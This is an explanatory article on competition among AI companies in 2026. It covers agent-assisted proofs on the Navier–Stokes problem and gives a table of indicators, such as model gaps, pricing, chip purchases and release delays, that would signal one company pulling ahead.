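In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Their combined running time was about a hundred years.

OpenAI owned all of these agents, so in economic terms they were part of one company. Stewart cites an estimate that the world could soon have nearly 2 billion agents at most, if they run on cheap models.

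In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a heavily AI-assisted proof of a version of the problem without the outside force that OpenAI's solution had needed. OpenAI's ability to organise thousands of agents had not put this harder version beyond a rival's reach.

### Signs of a widening lead

The evidence to late 2026 suggests that AI companies will keep competing with one another. Competition between countries looks less secure, because the United States has most of the chips and every record-setting model. Several measurements would change if one company began to pull far ahead of the others.

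| Measurement | Latest reading | Would favour a widening lead | Would favour continued rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the top two companies | From five points to about zero within eight days | A gap that keeps growing through several releases by each company | Frequent changes of leader |
| Open-weight lag | Four to six months | A longer lag in months as progress speeds up | A lag that shrinks as progress speeds up |
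| Price of the best models | The same at both leaders, and falling | A leader that raises prices and keeps its customers | Rivals that match each price cut |
| New chips | Four companies spending on a similar scale | One company buying most of a year's supply | Several large buyers and chip designers |
| Time between internal use and release | Unknown for most models | A leader that keeps its best models for its own research | Prompt release by every company |

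The first three measurements in the table could all look normal while a leader pulled ahead in secret. A company in the middle of a software intelligence explosion might keep selling an older model at a competitive price and appear only slightly ahead. The time between internal use and release is therefore the most informative measurement, but outsiders can't observe it unless companies disclose it.

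Any single reading can also have an innocent explanation. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public with limits on what users can do, while the related Mythos 5 can break into software that people had thought secure. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is holding back a model because it is dangerous or because keeping it private is profitable. A growing delay would be stronger evidence of a breakaway if the company's share of new chips rose at the same time and its next public model was far above the trend.
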